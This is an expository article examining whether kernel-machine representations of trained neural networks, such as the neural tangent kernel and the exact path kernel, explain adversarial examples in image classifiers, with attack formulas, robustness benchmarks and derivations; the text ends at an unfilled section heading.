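# Do kernel-machine representations of neural classifiers explain adversarial examples?

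## Adversarial examples, kernel machines and what counts as an explanation

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Typically, a neural network (a function with many adjustable parameters) labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network labels the altered photograph differently, often with high confidence. Researchers have known of this effect in deep networks since 2013 but still disagree about its cause.

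A kernel machine is an older and simpler kind of model that keeps its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as a kernel machine if it was trained by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the error through many small parameter changes. Every prediction is then a weighted comparison with the training data. A formula for what a network computes does not necessarily explain why the network fails, so this comparison may not show why a tiny change to the input can matter so much.

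### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, define an adversarial perturbation at $x$ as a vector $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \ne \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The choice of norm makes a large difference. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each,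 or 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 that is common for the same images.

This definition counts any change of label, even on an image that the classifier had wrong from the start. Robust accuracy uses the true label $y$ instead:

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = 1 - \Pr\{\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \ne y\}.$$

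Nobody can search every possible $\delta$ for a large network, so published figures give the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could only lower it.

### From a slow search to a single step

The puzzle began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change that would push an image $x$ into a chosen wrong class $t$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives their working version of the problem, with pixel values held between 0 and 1:

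$$\text{minimise over } x': \quad c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', t).$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original. The second is the network's loss for label $t$, which falls as the network's output shifts towards that wrong class. Szegedy and his co-authors solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and adjusted the constant $c$ to find the closest image that the network still classified as $t$.

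The changes were very small. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, later ran the same attack and measured the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It averaged 0.089 over 900 attacks on a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.0107 over 112 attacks on VGG16, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs. Two other findings from 2013 suggested that the effect was not specific to one training run. The same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on other subsets of the data, and shallow linear classifiers were also vulnerable.

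A much cheaper attack followed within a year. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the training loss $J$ as if it were linear near the input. A linear function rises fastest inside an $\ell_\infty$ budget when every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

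This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires computing one gradient. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a small deep maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A perturbation of a quarter of the pixel range is large, though MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

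Kurakin and colleagues refined the method by taking many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) recounts. In its usual form the iteration starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big),$$

where the clipping pulls every coordinate back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a loss that bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way. AutoAttack, now the standard yardstick, combines four attacks, some of which read the model's gradients while others see only its outputs.

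The linear approximation also gives an estimate of how far an input lies from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Let $f(x)$ now be the score of the correct class minus the score of its nearest rival, so that the boundary is where $f = 0$. A step $\delta$ changes $f$ by about $\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\delta$, and the smallest step that brings $f$ to zero has size

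$$r(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_*}.$$

The norm in the denominator depends on which norm defines the budget. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it is the Euclidean length of the input gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives, because every coordinate can change by the full budget at once.

Suppose the correct class leads by $f(x) = 2.0$ on a CIFAR-10 image, and each of the 3,072 derivatives has size 0.05. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is 153.6, so the boundary lies at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 2.0/153.6 = 0.013, or about 3.3/255, well within the usual perturbation budget. If the same small changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move $f$ by only 0.036. A network can therefore classify correctly under random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation of equal size. The difference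 between the two effects grows with the number of inputs, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

### How robust image classifiers are now

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the trainer attacks the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked inputs, which amounts to solving

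$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. The maxout network's error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues later used an iterated attack for the inner maximisation, and most of the strongest defences since have built on their version.

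The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, accepts attacks tailored to a single defence, and records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained. All robust accuracies below are for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The leaderboard rows date from April 2026, and RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list does not include the vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The ImageNet row comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and uses a sample of 1,000 images.

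| Data and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 92.16% | 67.73% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, adversarial training | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
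| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, adversarial training | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial training | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

These are the top models, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged all 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at this budget and found 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The defended models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

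Perfect robust accuracy is probably not attainable on CIFAR-10, because some attacks change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that its best model misclassified. In 727 of them, the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or added something that looked like another class. If people correctly classified every attacked image that the model did, their average accuracy would be about 90%, some 15 points above the best classifiers.

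Robustness in this sense is also narrow. Reznik and his co-authors generated pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual human answers about as often as chance (48.6–51.3%), while the majority answer of other people matched them 85–87% of the time. A theory of adversarial examples has to account for stability inside a stated budget, but not for human vision.

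### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function $K(x,z)$ that scores the similarity of two inputs. It must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative for any points $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$. Every kernel is an inner product $K(x,z) = \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is a feature map that turns inputs into vectors. For single numbers, the kernel $(1+xz)^2$ has the feature map $\varphi(x) = (1, \sqrt{2}\,x, x^2)$. Many useful kernels have feature maps with infinitely many coordinates, but the kernel values are enough, so nobody needs to write the coordinates down.

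A kernel machine with training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ has the form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i).$$

The constant $b$ is often zero. The representer theorem gives a reason for using this form. If we search the whole space of functions associated with a kernel for the best fit to the data, with a penalty on the size of the function, the solution is always a weighted sum of this kind.

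A case with three training points shows the machinery. Put them at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, with labels +1, +1 and −1, and use the Gaussian kernel $K(x,z) = e^{-(x-z)^2/2}$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and fades with distance. The Gram matrix, the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 & 0.011 \\ 0.607 & 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.011 & 0.135 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

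With $b = 0$, the machine returns the correct label at each training point if $G\alpha = y$, a system of three equations in three unknowns. The solution and the prediction at a new input, $x = 1.5$, are as follows.

| Training point | Label | Weight $\alpha_i$ | $K(1.5, x_i)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.497 | 0.325 | 0.161 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.850 | 0.882 | 0.751 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.121 | 0.325 | −0.364 |

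The products sum to 0.548, so the machine predicts +1, mostly because the new input resembles the training point at 1. The slope of $f$ at 1.5 is −1.163, so the first-order formula gives a distance to the boundary of 0.548/1.163 = 0.471. This is about 10% longer than the true distance, 0.428, because the function steepens on the way to the boundary.

Kernel machines can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though smooth kernels like this one encode the assumption that nearby inputs should have similar outputs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that this assumption fails for deep networks, so it would be slightly odd to look to smooth kernels for an explanation of the networks' fragility. But a kernel need not be smooth in a useful sense. The inner product $K(x,z) = x\cdot z$ is a kernel, and its machines are linear classifiers. One of these, a logistic regression that distinguished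 handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, had 99% error under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Other kernels come from training a neural network. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters and stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide. Path kernels sum the same comparison over training.

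### Four tests of an explanation

Kernel machines can be fragile or robust, so showing that a network has a kernel form does little to explain its adversarial examples. Explaining them requires identifying a property of the kernel and connecting it to the network's errors on those examples. Four tests distinguish such an explanation from a mere redescription.

The fidelity test requires the kernel model to match the network on perturbed inputs as well as clean ones, because agreement on clean data is only weak evidence of agreement on perturbed data. For example, if inputs have two coordinates and the second is zero in all the data, the functions $f = x_1$ and $g = x_1 + 100x_2$ agree on every data point. But at the point (0.5, 0), lowering $x_2$ by 0.01 leaves $f$ at 0.5 and changes $g$ from 0.5 to −0.5. An attacker looks for directions like $x_2$. Bell reports extremely close agreement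 between a network and its exact path kernel on 100 test points, which supports the algebra, but the fidelity test requires checking agreement on attacked points.

A kernel account should also predict which perturbations will succeed before anyone runs the attack on the network. It could rank images by their computed distance to the decision boundary. Yadav and colleagues have shown how to measure the actual distances. For 388 images of clothing, they used bisection to find the smallest perturbation budget at which AutoAttack succeeded. This test needs a baseline because adversarial examples transfer easily between models. In the 2014 experiments, examples built against the adversarially trained network still caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one. So if perturbations computed from a kernel model fool the network, that proves little unless they do better than perturbations computed from an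 unrelated classifier.

An explanation must also pass the contrast test, which requires the property it names to separate fragile classifiers from robust ones. The two WideResNet-28-10 models in the table above share an architecture and differ by less than three points in clean accuracy, yet one has a robust accuracy of zero and the other 67.73%. Both were trained by gradient descent, so both have a kernel form. An exact representation holds at every input, so it passes the fidelity test automatically, but because it holds for robust and fragile networks alike, it cannot explain the difference between them. Only a property of the particular kernel or weights could. Rival accounts that put the cause in the data must also pass the contrast test.

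Correlation could still mislead, so an intervention test is needed. Changing the kernel property while leaving the rest alone as far as possible should change robustness in the predicted direction. A control run by Goodfellow and his co-authors shows what such a test requires. They trained networks on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, and error under attack stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%, against 17.9% with adversarial training. Perturbing the training images greatly reduced error only when the perturbations were adversarial.

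An intervention must also preserve clean accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is stable but useless. The attack used to test it must be strong, because some changes to a model leave the decision boundary in place but spoil the gradients that the attack follows, so robustness appears to rise when it has not. This is called gradient masking, and attacks that use no gradients partly guard against it. A defence called k-winners-take-all scored 18.50% on RobustBench under standard AutoAttack, but 7.40% after testers added a restart of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of a gradient-free one.

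## How a trained network can be written as a kernel machine

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters by adding up contributions from the training examples. Any change in the network's output is therefore also a sum over training examples, which closely resembles a kernel machine. But the contributions change during training, and the neural tangent kernel, the path kernel and the exact path kernel handle this differently.

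Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network with one output and parameters $\theta$, and let the training loss be $\sum_i \ell(f(x_i;\theta), y_i)$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's output. The gradients here are with respect to the parameters, whereas an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input. For a small step, the output at a new input $x$ changes by about $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$, so

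$$f(x;\theta_{s+1}) - f(x;\theta_s) \approx -\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\, K_s(x,x_i), \qquad K_s(x,z) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta_s).$$

The function $K_s$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same parameter changes would raise the output at both inputs. Every step adds a small kernel machine to the network, but $K_s$ and $\ell'_i$ differ from step to step, and a kernel machine needs one kernel and one set of weights.

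### Very wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which the kernel stops changing. Near the initial parameters $\theta_0$, a smooth network is roughly linear in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient at $\theta_0$ can be a complicated function of $x$, but it stays the same throughout training. It is therefore a fixed feature map, and the inner product of the gradients at two inputs is a fixed kernel.

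For this approximation to hold, the parameters must move so little that the gradients hardly change, while the output still moves enough to fit the labels. Great width makes both possible. Take one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x),$$

whose parameters start as independent standard normal numbers. Differentiating gives

$$K(x,z) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\sigma(u_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(u_j\cdot z) + v_j^2\,\sigma'(u_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(u_j\cdot z)\;x\cdot z\Big].$$

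The kernel is an average over $m$ random units, so it converges to a fixed value as $m$ grows. Every derivative of $f$ contains a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so training moves each parameter by order $1/\sqrt m$. The output then changes by a sum of about $m$ terms, each of order $1/m$, which does not shrink as $m$ grows. The kernel changes only by order $1/\sqrt m$ because it is an average.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the same happens at any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function $\sigma$ and the variance of the initial parameters. For the proof, they assumed a smooth activation function and took the layer widths to infinity one after another. They also trained four-layer networks of widths 500 and 10,000 from ten random starts each. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in the narrower networks but had hardly changed in the wider ones. Training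 in which the kernel hardly changes is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, $\ell = \tfrac12(f-y)^2$, we can solve the training process exactly. Make the steps infinitely small, so that training runs in continuous time $t$, and let $r(t)$ be the vector of errors $f(x_i)-y_i$ on the training examples. With $G$ the Gram matrix and $k(x)$ the vector of kernel values $K(x,x_i)$,

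$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -G\,r, \qquad \frac{df(x)}{dt} = -k(x)^\top r(t).$$

The errors therefore decay as $r(t)=e^{-Gt}r(0)$. Substituting this into the equation for $f(x)$ and integrating to infinite time gives, for an invertible $G$,

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top G^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $f_0(X)$ its outputs on the training examples. If the untrained network outputs zero everywhere, this is the kernel machine with $G\alpha = y$, the same system of equations as in the example with three training points. Otherwise the random function $f_0(x)$ remains in the formula as an extra term that depends on the input.

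The solution also shows the order in which a wide network fits its data. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 MNIST digits, the three largest eigenvalues in Jacot and colleagues' normalisation were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a nearly constant function, which the network fits about 42 times as fast as any pattern that distinguishes one digit from another.

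*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extends the result beyond squared loss to a family of losses with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the last layer's weights. With the hinge loss, the infinitely wide network becomes a support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. For a finite network of width $m$, the paper's bound on the difference between the network's output and the kernel machine's shrinks in proportion to $\ln m/(\lambda\sqrt m)$.

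They also used the equivalence to certify robustness, by finding a radius within which no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can change the label. For a given radius, they bounded every kernel value from above and below, then added up the weighted bounds, using the lower bound for training examples with positive weights and the upper bound for those with negative weights. If the sum is still positive, an input that the machine classified as positive keeps its label. The kernel below is that of an infinitely wide two-layer network, and the task is to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

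| Kernel machine | Penalty $\lambda$ | Test accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0 | 99.95% | 0.000033 |
| Kernel regression | 1 | 99.95% | 0.0010 |
| Kernel regression | 1,000 | 99.76% | 0.026 |
| Support vector machine | 0.064 | 99.95% | 0.0081 |

All four machines have the same kernel and differ only in their weights, yet the certified radius varies by a factor of almost 800. Some of this variation probably comes from the bound, which assumes the worst case for each training example separately and is most pessimistic when large positive and negative weights nearly cancel. Even so, the kernel without its weights is not enough to determine how robust a classifier is.

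### Domingos's path kernel

Ordinary networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dealt with this by following the kernel along the way. As the learning rate goes to zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla_\theta L$, where $L$ is the total training loss. By the chain rule, the output at $x$ changes at the rate

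$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i).$$

Integrating from the start of training to time $T$ gives

$$f(x;\theta_T) = f(x;\theta_0) - \sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

This holds at any width and for any architecture that is differentiable in its parameters. It is not yet a kernel machine, because the loss derivative sits inside the integral with the kernel. Domingos separated them by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel $P(x,x_i) = \int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$:

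$$f(x;\theta_T) = b(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n a_i(x)\,P(x,x_i), \qquad a_i(x) = -\frac{\int_0^T \ell'_i(t)K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}.$$

The constant term $b(x)$ is the output of the untrained network. Domingos acknowledged that both $b(x)$ and the weights $a_i(x)$ depend on the test input. An ordinary kernel machine uses the same weights for every input.

Suppose training has an early and a late phase, each lasting one unit of time, and one training example has a loss derivative of −1.0 in the early phase and −0.2 in the late one. Here is what that example contributes to the output at three test inputs that all have the same path kernel value with it.

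| Test input | $K_t$, early | $K_t$, late | Path kernel | Contribution | Weight $a_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

All three inputs have the same path kernel value with the training example, but that training example contributes three times as much to the output for C as to the output for A. Domingos described $a_i(x)$ as an average loss derivative, but it can fall outside the range of the loss derivative's values because tangent kernel values can be negative. This happens for C, whose weight is larger in magnitude than any value the loss derivative took.

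Any function $f$ can be written in this form if the weights may depend on $x$. With one training point $x_1$ and a kernel $K$ that is never zero, the weight $a_1(x) = f(x)/K(x,x_1)$ gives $f(x) = a_1(x)K(x,x_1)$. The useful part of Domingos's theorem is therefore the integral formula, before he separates the weights from the kernel.

Chen and colleagues tried to repair the weights. If the loss derivative on each example keeps its sign during training, as it does for the hinge and logistic losses, that sign can be the weight and the size of the derivative can move into the kernel:

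$$a_i = -\mathrm{sign}(\ell'_i), \qquad K(x,x_i) = \int_0^T e^{-\lambda(T-t)}\,|\ell'_i(t)|\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

The weights are now fixed numbers, and with a penalty $\lambda$, the constant term $e^{-\lambda T}f(x;\theta_0)$ fades during training. But the new function is usually not symmetric. For example, let $\lambda=0$ and let the tangent kernel between two training examples be 1 in both of two phases of training. If the loss derivative has size 1.0 and then 0.1 on $x_1$, and 1.0 and then 0.6 on $x_2$, then $K(x_1,x_2)=1.6$ and $K(x_2,x_1)=1.1$. Chen and colleagues noted that their kernel is valid only while the size of the loss derivative is constant, as it is early in training with the hinge loss. Without symmetry there is no feature map and no RKHS norm, both of which a kernel explanation of fragility would need. The RKHS norm measures a function's size and limits how fast its output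 can change between similar inputs.

A symmetric version does exist for the loss itself. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a loss path kernel, which compares two labelled examples $z$ and $z'$ through the gradients of their losses:

$$K_T(z,z') = \int_0^T \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta_t)\,dt.$$

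The kernel $K_T$ includes the loss derivative for each of its two examples, so swapping them doesn't change its value. The same chain-rule argument shows that the final loss on $z$ is its initial loss minus $\sum_i K_T(z,z_i)$. The weights in the sum are now constant, but the formula gives a loss, so it needs a label for the test input.

### Testing Domingos's theorem on simple cases

Domingos argued that his theorem helps explain why deep networks can fail as a query moves away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods are expected to fail this way in high dimensions. The argument does not fit adversarial examples well, because an adversarial image is about as far from the training data as the original image. Distance in input space also does not determine the path kernel. Domingos pointed out that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs and still close in gradient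 space.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, examined the theorem on problems small enough for the kernel to be computed. They first replaced gradient flow with discrete gradient descent steps, which adds an error of order $\sum_k \eta_k^2$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. The error vanishes for linear regression, whose tangent kernel is $x\cdot z$. For other models the bound can be weak. In their main setting of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the sum is 1.

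The first classifier was trained to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points in a disc of radius 0.5. After training on 1,024 points, a network with hidden layers of ten units classified all of them correctly, and its boundary was close to a circle of radius 0.75. The 100 training points most similar to a test point under the normalised tangent kernel were roughly its nearest neighbours in the plane. When the task was to separate two half-planes, the kernel differed more from ordinary distance, and most of a point's closest neighbours under the kernel shared its label.

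In a third task, the kernel's similarity did not follow distance in the input space at all. Each input was a string of 64 numbers, all zero except for two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. A nearest-neighbour classifier in the input space cannot solve this task, because two strings at equal distance from a third can have different labels. The network nevertheless classified all 2,016 possible strings correctly after training on 1,024 points. Its kernel values were highest for pairs of strings that had exactly one of their two ones in the same position. Courtois and colleagues could not work out from this how the network told the classes apart.

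They also trained a support vector machine on the tangent features of the disc-and-circle network, and it classified the points perfectly. This had to be possible because a linear function of the tangent features can exactly reproduce any network whose last layer is linear. The gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the hidden layer's output, so the tangent features include everything the last layer uses.

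Finally, Courtois and colleagues trained a larger network, a U-Net, to fill in a shape from its outline. On images like those in training, the overlap between its output and the correct shape was 99.80%, but for one much more complicated outline it fell to 51%. They took such failures as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. The evidence for this is thin, because they could not compute the kernel for a problem of that size. Also, in a one-dimensional version of the task, a specially designed network trained on strings with 10 ones reached an error of $10^{-7}$ on strings with 20. Both networks came from gradient-based training, so both have a path-kernel form, and that form alone does not explain why only one did well on unfamiliar inputs.

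### Other optimisers and larger steps

Domingos assumed full-batch gradient descent, which practitioners rarely use. They compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples and often add momentum or rescale the updates to individual parameters. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives versions of his formula for stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Momentum adds earlier gradients with weights that shrink over time, while RMSprop and Adam change how much each parameter direction counts in the kernel.

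Their formulas allow a finite learning rate but leave a remainder proportional to it. They also describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, whereas an attacker faces one trained network. Their assumptions exclude ReLU, $\sigma(u)=\max(0,u)$, the activation function in many image classifiers.

The same three then reduced the remainder to order $\eta^2$. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, added a term that compares gradients through the curvature of the training loss:

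$$K^{\mathrm{cur}}_t(x,z) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)^\top\, H_t\, \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The term enters with a factor $\eta/2$, and small batches add another that depends on the sampling noise. Since $H_t$ can have negative eigenvalues, $K^{\mathrm{cur}}_t$ need not be positive semi-definite. In both papers the loss derivative remains inside the integral, so the weights still depend on the test input if one separates them as Domingos did.

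### The exact path kernel

An exact formula for finite steps was already available for classifiers. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, followed the steps that the optimiser actually took. They joined the parameters before and after each step by a straight line,

$$\theta_s(t) = \theta_s + t\,(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s), \qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

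Along this line the parameters move at a constant rate, $-\eta\sum_i\ell'_{i,s}\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s)$, because the optimiser computed the training gradients once, at the start of the step. The test input's gradient does vary along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$f(x;\theta_{s+1}) - f(x;\theta_s) = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_{i,s}\int_0^1 \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s(t))\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s)\,dt.$$

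This equation is exact for any step size. The integral accounts for the gradient changing during the step, which a model with one parameter, $f(x;\theta)=\theta^2x$, can illustrate. If a step moves $\theta$ from 1 to 1.5, the output at $x=1$ rises by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. The gradient at the start is 2, so using it for the whole step gives an estimated change of 2 × 0.5 = 1.00. Averaging the gradient over 10 evenly spaced points, beginning at the start of the step, raises the estimate to 1.225, and using 200 points raises it to 1.249.

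Adding up all the steps gives the trained network's output. This sum is not yet a kernel machine because the integral is not symmetric, the constant term may depend on $x$, and the loss derivative changes from step to step.

The asymmetry arises because the test gradient moves along the line while the training gradient stays at its start. Bell and colleagues removed it by giving every input a hidden marker, 1 for training inputs and 0 for all others. Their feature map checks the marker:

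$$\phi_{s,t}(x) = \begin{cases}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s) & \text{if } x \text{ is a training input,}\\ \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s(t)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The kernel for step $s$ is then $\int_0^1\phi_{s,t}(x)\cdot\phi_{s,t}(z)\,dt$. It is symmetric because the same map applies to both inputs. It is positive semi-definite because, for any numbers $c_i$,

$$\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\int_0^1\phi_{s,t}(x_i)\cdot\phi_{s,t}(x_j)\,dt = \int_0^1\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\phi_{s,t}(x_i)\Big\|^2dt \;\ge\; 0.$$

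The drawback is that a training image and an identical test image have different features, though the difference shrinks as the step size does. An attacked image always counts as a test input, so its features don't switch from one kind to the other during an attack.

The formula uses a constant term for the untrained network's output, so it is exact only if that output is the same for every input $x$. Bell and colleagues met this condition by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training.

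A classifier usually turns its class scores $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ with the softmax function, and the loss is $-\ln p_y$ for the correct class $y$. Bell and colleagues counted the logarithm of the softmax as the network's last layer, so the outputs are $f_k = \ln p_k$ and the loss is $-f_y$. The loss derivative with respect to the outputs is therefore −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, at every step of training.

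Their appendix confirms this derivative, and also that the argument fails if the softmax belongs to the loss instead of the network, or if the loss is squared error. But its proof treats each output as having a separate kernel. This would give an example of class 3 no weight in the output for class 5, although the two outputs share parameters and training on one changes the other. A later part of the appendix fixes this by making the kernel a matrix with an entry for every pair of classes. The prediction for class $k$ is then

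$$f_k(x) = b + \eta\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_s\int_0^1\phi^{(k)}_{s,t}(x)\cdot\phi^{(y_i)}_{s,t}(x_i)\,dt,$$

where the superscript indicates the class whose log-probability we differentiate. The appendix also sets $b=0$, while a zero last layer actually gives $b=\ln(1/C)$ for $C$ classes, or −2.303 for ten. This slip is harmless, since $b$ is the same for every class and does not affect which one wins.

With these corrections the step holds, and every training example has the same weight, $\eta$, because the changing loss derivative is now part of the features. With two classes and a single score $z$, the gradient of $\ln p$ is $(1-p)\nabla_\theta z$, so a training example's features shrink as the network becomes confident about it. A test input's features include a similar factor, which makes the result symmetric, unlike the repair by Chen and colleagues. The construction is the loss path kernel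 with finite steps and a candidate class $k$ in place of the test input's label.

With the hidden marker, though, the features of training inputs could carry any loss derivative, including that of squared error, and the kernel would still be symmetric, positive semi-definite and exact. The log-softmax also gives training and test inputs nearly the same features when the steps are small, so the kernel compares features of the same kind.

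Bell and colleagues extended the derivation to variable step sizes and random batches. The derivation also covers adversarial training if the sum runs over the perturbed images.

### What the exact kernel looked like in experiments

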